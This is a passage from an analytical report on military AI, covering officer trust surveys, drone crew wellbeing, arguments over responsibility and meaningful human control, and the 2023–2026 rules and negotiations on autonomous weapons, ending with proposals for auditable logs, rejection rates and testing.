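| Feature | Average trust, 0 to 1 | On the original scale, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
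| Human and machine share control | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Used for gathering intelligence | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0.47 | 2.9 |

Full autonomy lowered trust, but the average stayed above the neutral midpoint of 3. Only the version with the most civilian casualties averaged below 3. Trust was 0.31 lower with the most civilian casualties than with the fewest, a difference over three times the effect of full autonomy. This suggests that the officers cared more about what a weapon did than about who controlled it. But the comparison depends on the ranges Lushenko chose, and a smaller range of casualties would probably have produced a smaller effect.

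The officers also knew the outcome before they gave their rating, whereas a real commander has to decide whether to trust a system before learning how many civilians it will kill. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes a technology in use during a war and doesn't mention advice to leaders.

The sample was small. *Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute account of what appears to be the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. One officer in Lushenko's survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

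Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow surveyed American cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) and questioned the assumption that younger soldiers trust AI more. According to Lushenko's later summary, the cadets distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and didn't want to hand decisions entirely to machines.

iHLS's *Enhancing Trust in Manned-Unmanned Teams* reports a survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, and concludes that frontline personnel are more apprehensive than their commanders about working with unmanned systems. Cadets are still in training, so they can't speak for people at the front.

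None of these surveys tracked what respondents did with a real system, which may differ from their answers. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they say they don't trust. Soldiers also use what their army issues, whether or not they would have chosen it. Holbrook's participants usually gave way to a robot even though it had warned them it could be wrong. Answers to general questions about AI probably predict little about how an operator will respond to a particular label on a blurred image.

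### Losing skill and purpose

Soldiers may object to automation even when they trust it, because it can take away the part of the job they were good at. *Human-Machine Integration and Service Member Well-being* (2024), by the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness at Penn State, reviews this problem for the US Army. Like Bainbridge, it warns that people who only monitor machines may lose skills. It also warns that soldiers may feel inadequate when the machine fails and lose their sense of purpose.

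The argument about purpose comes from the ethicist Jai Galliott, who holds that people need to set goals and achieve them by their own actions, and that highly automated systems can interrupt this process. The argument is reasonable, but the review cites no measurements of soldiers' skill or purpose before and after automation. One of its examples also counts against the argument, since the review attributes a mistake by the crew of the USS *Vincennes* to the ship's automated system.

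In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss a more extreme possibility, teams of humans commanded by AI, which they call "minotaurs". This is a forecast, and no survey has yet covered how soldiers who work this way feel about it.

Loss of skill would be fairly easy to measure. Every few months, an army could test pilots who use terminal guidance on a simulated attack flown by hand, and compare their results with those of pilots who always fly by hand. Loss of purpose is harder to measure, because automation may remove tedious work as well as satisfying work. A pilot who no longer spends hours steering might feel useless, or might be glad to have more time to study the target.

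### Who answers and who stays silent

About half the crew members invited to the 2012 survey took part. The true PTSD rate among all crews would be about 2.1% if those who didn't answer had no symptoms, and about 6.5% if they were twice as likely as respondents to meet the criteria. The survey could overstate or understate the rate, since someone in distress may welcome the chance to report it or may avoid any reminder of work.

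Response rates also varied between commands, from 57% in Air Combat Command to 27% in special operations. If special operations crews witness more killing, the survey missed many of the people with the most exposure.

Stigma affects the answers as well. An Air Force pilot with a diagnosed mental disorder loses flying status until treatment succeeds and the service grants a waiver, and often can't fly for three months to a year even then. Otto and Webber's records contain only people who sought help despite this risk. The 2012 questionnaire was anonymous, but commanders sent the invitation, and crews could complete it at their workstations during duty hours. Chappelle and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have played down their symptoms. Complaints about sleep carry less stigma, which may be one reason drone pilots had 32% more diagnosed sleep disorders than other Air Force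 occupations but so few other diagnoses.

A larger gap, for the people on the ground, is that none of the health studies recorded whether distressed or exhausted operators identified targets less accurately. Chappelle's team worry that poor sleep harms attention and decision-making, which is plausible, but they didn't measure the crews' decisions. Healthy crews also aren't necessarily careful. An operator may have no symptoms because she has never harmed a bystander, because she copes well, or because she has stopped caring whom she hits.

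An air force could investigate this by having crews identify people in recordings of old missions at the start and end of a shift. If it used recordings in which it already knew who the people were, researchers could match the crews' errors to sleep, distress and recent strikes. The crews would need protection from punishment for their answers, or the most troubled operators would again have good reason to stay silent.

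## Arguments about human control and responsibility

An air force can promise crews that it won't punish them for their answers in a study, but after a real strike on the wrong people, the survivors and the courts will want to know who is responsible. That is harder to determine when software did part of the work.

### Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

The philosopher Rob Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime.

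Sparrow asks who could be held responsible in the pilot's place. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army about the weapon's limits, because a machine that makes its own choices will do things they neither intended nor could predict. He also argues that the commander never ordered an attack on those soldiers, and is less responsible for the machine's choices the more freely it makes them. He thinks blaming the machine is pointless because something that can't suffer can't be punished. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

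Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Longo's (2026) review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, traces the term to a 2004 article by Matthias. It also describes later work that separates blame from explanation and prevention. Even if nobody deserves punishment for a strike, a victim's family may still be owed an explanation, and someone should have had the job of preventing the strike.

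The usual reply to Sparrow is that commanders and designers answer for the risks they accept. Suppose each drone has a 2% chance of attacking something that isn't a target, and a commander sends 100. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The commander can't know who the victim will be, but he knows there will probably be one. He can fairly be asked whether the military gain was worth it and why he didn't choose an emptier area. The designers can answer for any faults they hid or didn't look for.

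This reply works only if someone has measured the 2%. CSIS gave no error rate for any of the visual recognition systems it described in Ukraine. A commander with an untested system can't weigh the risk, although he and the officials who issued it can still be held responsible for using it untested. The reply is also stronger in ethics than in criminal law. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a careless commander may have had neither.

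Sparrow's imagined aircraft has reasons for what it does, whereas the recognition software on current drones matches images to labels. Calling the software's mistake a "choice" would give the people who built and launched the drone an undeserved excuse. A gap in responsibility can also arise when people make all the decisions. They did in the Kabul strike, but the inspector general found no violation of the law and recommended no criminal discipline.

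### When the operator takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes almost the reverse problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator with little real control can absorb the blame for an accident in the same way, which protects the machine's reputation and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators had the authority to act but their instruments did not show them what was wrong.

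Both arguments can be right about the same strike, because Sparrow writes about whom it is fair to blame and Elish about whom people actually blame.

The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers "to ready" in April 2003 is a good candidate for what Elish calls a crumple zone, because he didn't realise that his order would release a missile. The Predator pilot in Uruzgan doesn't fit the description well. He deserved criticism because he had hours to report what the analysts thought, and he weakened their warnings about children.

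Longo cites Sterz and others, who list what a supervisor needs for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The Patriot officer had the power to stop the launch but lacked some of the relevant knowledge, which puts much of the responsibility on whoever trained him and designed the procedure. The Russian operators who chased civilians around Kherson had power, knowledge and a clear view, but their intentions were criminal.

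Software may also make operators feel less responsible, as it did the Belgian cadets, without making anyone else feel more responsible. If the same happens in war, an operator may feel least responsible under an arrangement that puts her name on every approval. An inquiry could use the Responsibility Quantification model to show that her approvals had almost no influence on what the system attacked.

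### Two conditions for meaningful control

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" is popular partly because it is vague. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) with two conditions, neither of which requires a person to press a button.

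The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects.

The earlier example of a reviewer who received 68 alerts, 49 of them false, shows how these conditions apply to a stream of alerts. One test of tracking is whether changing a fact changes the outcome. If a man on the screen drops his rifle and raises his hands, his surrender is a decisive reason to hold fire. Software that recognises only "soldier" doesn't respond to the surrender, so the system tracks that reason only if the reviewer notices and refuses. She stops 80% of ordinary false alerts when she judges each one independently,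 40% when she defers half the time, and none when she approves everything, in which case the system behaves as it would without her.

An operator who approves an attack satisfies the tracing condition if she knows how often the software is wrong in that light and at that range, and accepts responsibility for the approval. If she doesn't know, her commander might. But if the manufacturer has recently changed the software, the only person who understands it could be an engineer far from the front who doesn't consider the attack his responsibility. In that case, nobody satisfies the condition.

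A weapon can meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot. For example, an officer who knows her ship's defensive gun well might switch it on for ten minutes against incoming missiles in an empty stretch of sea. The gun does what she has good reason to want, and she can answer for it. A weapon whose reviewer has five seconds per alert may meet neither condition, even though the rules put her in the loop.

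Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control as a matter of degree and set no threshold, so an army can't use their definition to decide whether stopping 80% of false alerts is enough. Without the word "moral" in the tracking condition, the attacks around Kherson would count as model cases of control, because a drone that a man steers into a cyclist responds perfectly to his wishes.

In November 2026, Longo warned that organisations turn a principle such as human control into logs, confirmation prompts and sign-offs, which may "merely demonstrate control on paper". The operator remains formally responsible but loses any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. Longo also cites Green, who argued in 2022 that requiring a human in the loop can encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from institutions to front-line staff. An army might buy a recognition system it would otherwise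 have rejected, on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes.

Longo's report is a review with no new measurements, but Dunlap's operators accepted proposals automatically, much as Longo predicts. Human checks can still catch errors, however. When the West Point cadets could compare advice with a picture, they followed wrong advice only about 8% of the time.

### The case for taking people out

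Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks that human involvement can make decisions worse. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. Its designers can also leave out fear, anger and the desire for revenge. He expects robots to avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people fit new information to what they already believe, and cites the shooting down of the Iranian airliner as an example.

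Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though he doesn't claim they will behave perfectly. As evidence that soldiers don't set a high standard, he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. His proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that breaks the rules its programmers gave it.

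The *Vincennes* case supports his argument, since the ship's computer had the right data and the frightened crew didn't use it. The Uruzgan case supports it less, because the drone crew were in Nevada, in no danger, and still misjudged the convoy because of what they expected to see. Training images can build similar expectations into software, because they determine what it classifies as an armoured vehicle.

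Much of Arkin's case is an argument for remote operation, which already lets a ground robot's operator wait for a clearer sign of surrender. An army can get that benefit without letting the robot decide whether to fire.

The argument about revenge is stronger, but the ethical governor restrains a weapon only if its owners want it to. Programmers could just as easily give it the "red zone" rule from Kherson. It would follow that rule, whereas some human operators might refuse.

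The Cipher Brief makes a more urgent argument for automation, that requiring human approval for every interception in a mass attack could cost lives. In the earlier example, one operator could approve only 40 of 100 interceptions, but three operators could have kept up. If all 100 drones arrived within a minute, 25 operators would be needed, and an air-defence unit is unlikely to have that many waiting. An army could instead have an officer make the decision before the attack, when there is time, by confirming that a sector holds no friendly aircraft and then allowing automatic fire there for a few minutes.

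Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that an autonomous weapon that kills without human deliberation treats its victim as an object. Better software would not resolve this objection, even if it made the weapon more accurate, because still nobody would have considered whether to spare that person. But an artillery shell cannot deliberate either, and a human operator who mocks the man he is killing shows him no more respect than a machine would. The objection is most convincing when somebody could have looked at the victim and made a decision, and it does not apply when the target is an incoming drone with nobody aboard.

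A more practical difficulty is that the context can change after someone activates a weapon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. It looks the same throughout, so a weapon activated while the bus carried soldiers could destroy it once it is civilian again.

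Software can also fail unpredictably. Suppose, using invented figures, that human operators make 20 wrong attacks in every 1,000 and software makes ten on average. If each battle involves 1,000 attacks and all the software's errors come from one flaw that appears in one battle out of 100, the software makes no wrong attacks in 99 battles and 1,000 in the other. Arkin could be right about the average, and Scharre would still have good reason to want someone who can stop the software after its first wrong attack.

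These positions conflict less than they seem to. The ICRC would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles. Its proposal could therefore still allow interceptors such as Octopus, which are the strongest case for automatic fire. The main disagreement is over autonomous attacks on people and on vehicles whose use can change.

### How the rules differ in their wording

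The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Judgment" is a weaker requirement than "control", because a commander can exercise judgment when launching a weapon and have no way to stop it later. US officials say that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission.

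Lesser-known parts of the directive are stricter. Weapons must work in realistic tests against opponents who adapt. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against mass attacks, if they target objects rather than people.

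The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding. It covers all military AI, including decision-support systems that aren't connected to any weapon. Under its final version, personnel should exercise "appropriate care", which leaves open whether a person decides on any particular attack.

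The ICRC wants limits on targets as well as a standard of judgment. Its August 2026 paper proposes a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. The ban would cover a weapon designed to detect and attack soldiers, however well it performed in tests.

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on elements of a possible new instrument. The group's *Rolling text*, a provisional draft dated 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a term about as flexible as the American "appropriate". Earlier in 2025, the chair had asked states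 whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

| Text | Words on the human role | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Whether anyone judges each attack |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Appropriate care" | Whether a person decides on the attack |
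| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | How much control each context needs |
| ICRC proposal, August 2026 | No targeting of people; only "military objectives by nature" | How closely people must supervise the permitted uses |

Two of these texts deal directly with automation bias. The Political Declaration calls for training so that people understand a system well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The December draft is broader and says states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" throughout a weapon's life. These could include changing a display or slowing the rate of alerts. The broader wording fits the experiments better, because they gave only indirect evidence that training helps.

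However, the December clause only says what "should" be done. The introduction to that part of the draft separates its measures from states' legal obligations, and in *Box IV* (2026) Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete that wording. The phrase "as much as possible" weakens the clause further, since a unit in a hurry can always claim that it did what it could.

Under another clause in the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", a drone without a radio, as the V2U appears to be, could satisfy the clause with a self-destruct timer even though nobody could call it back.

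### What states decided in 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after a week of late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening it. The changes removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the scope from international law in general to the law of war. The UN General Assembly had affirmed in its December resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), that human rights law also applies. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the automation-bias clause among the cuts, but its list is a summary, so the clause may also have been removed.

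Word order may matter too. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Three days later, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A state could read that phrase as allowing software to have control as long as a human exercises judgment somewhere. Human Rights Watch nevertheless understands the adopted report as requiring human control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control at every phase.

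In the same transcript, the chair explains which weapons the report covers. The test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended as its main function. Personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, but a weapon counts as autonomous if they give it a category of target and it selects which objects to attack. A drone sent after one identified column of trucks would therefore differ from a drone sent to look for trucks. Read literally, the test might also cover a drone with an autonomous mode while a pilot is flying it by hand.

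In September, delegates also said what they wanted from the convention's review conference in November, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria thought the expert report fell well short of its hopes and warned that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch sought a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

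The conference ended early on 21 November without that mandate. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026), states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. A binding protocol is still possible, but no state has committed to one.

Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. According to LB.ua, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, although its former defence minister had argued for acquiring autonomous weapons first and helping to write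 the rules later.

States could also work through the General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. In October, 163 states in its First Committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. A treaty that began there could set a standard for the states that joined. It wouldn't bind the United States or Russia if they stayed out, even though Russia's drones in Ukraine are the ones that most need regulating.

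### Duties that someone could check

An inspector can't measure "appropriate" judgment, but she can measure how long people took to decide and how often they said no.

Software can record when an alert appeared, when the operator opened the image and when she approved the attack. A short review time proves little by itself, because some targets are obvious, but it means more when considered with the rejection rate. In the earlier example, the independent reviewer rejects about 41 of the 68 alerts. If tests had shown that most alerts were false, and a unit's logs showed that its reviewers spent three seconds on each alert and rejected one in 50, their approvals would be a formality. If the software were right 99% of the time, the same rejection rate could be reasonable.

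Trainers can check judgment more directly by inserting false alerts into an exercise. If a reviewer sees 100 of them and rejects 80, her true rate of rejecting false alerts is probably between about 70% and 90%. Such an exercise is also a better test of training than a certificate for hours attended. For a system like Patriot, it should also check that every officer knows which order releases a missile.

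Testing is the easiest duty to quantify. If software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. They need 300 trials without an error to show a rate below 1%, and 30,000 to show a rate below one in 10,000. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. An update can change how the software behaves, so a unit that receives new software every week may never have a tested version. An army could shorten the process by retesting only the functions that the update affected, but then it has to show that the others stayed the same.

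The December draft includes realistic testing, training and understandable interfaces, and requires reviews of updates that significantly affect how a weapon selects or attacks targets. The strength of these duties depends on how much access outsiders get. States would exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily and investigate possible violations through "internal mechanisms". World Central Kitchen objected to that kind of investigation after the deaths of its staff. Türkiye insisted that the final report shouldn't require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors wouldn't need the code if they could run their own tests on the finished system.

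Longo recommends that logs record an operator's reasons at the time as well as the outcome. An inquiry could then distinguish an overloaded operator from one who broke the rules or one who followed rules that others reasonably dispute. In Uruzgan, the analysts' time-stamped messages partly served this purpose by recording a doubt that the pilot never passed on.

The references to traceability that states cut in September would have supported such records. Such records matter most for weapons that lose contact, because a drone that explodes at its target destroys any data stored on board. Its unit could still record before launch who chose the search area, which kinds of object the software could attack, how long the drone could search and which software version it was running.
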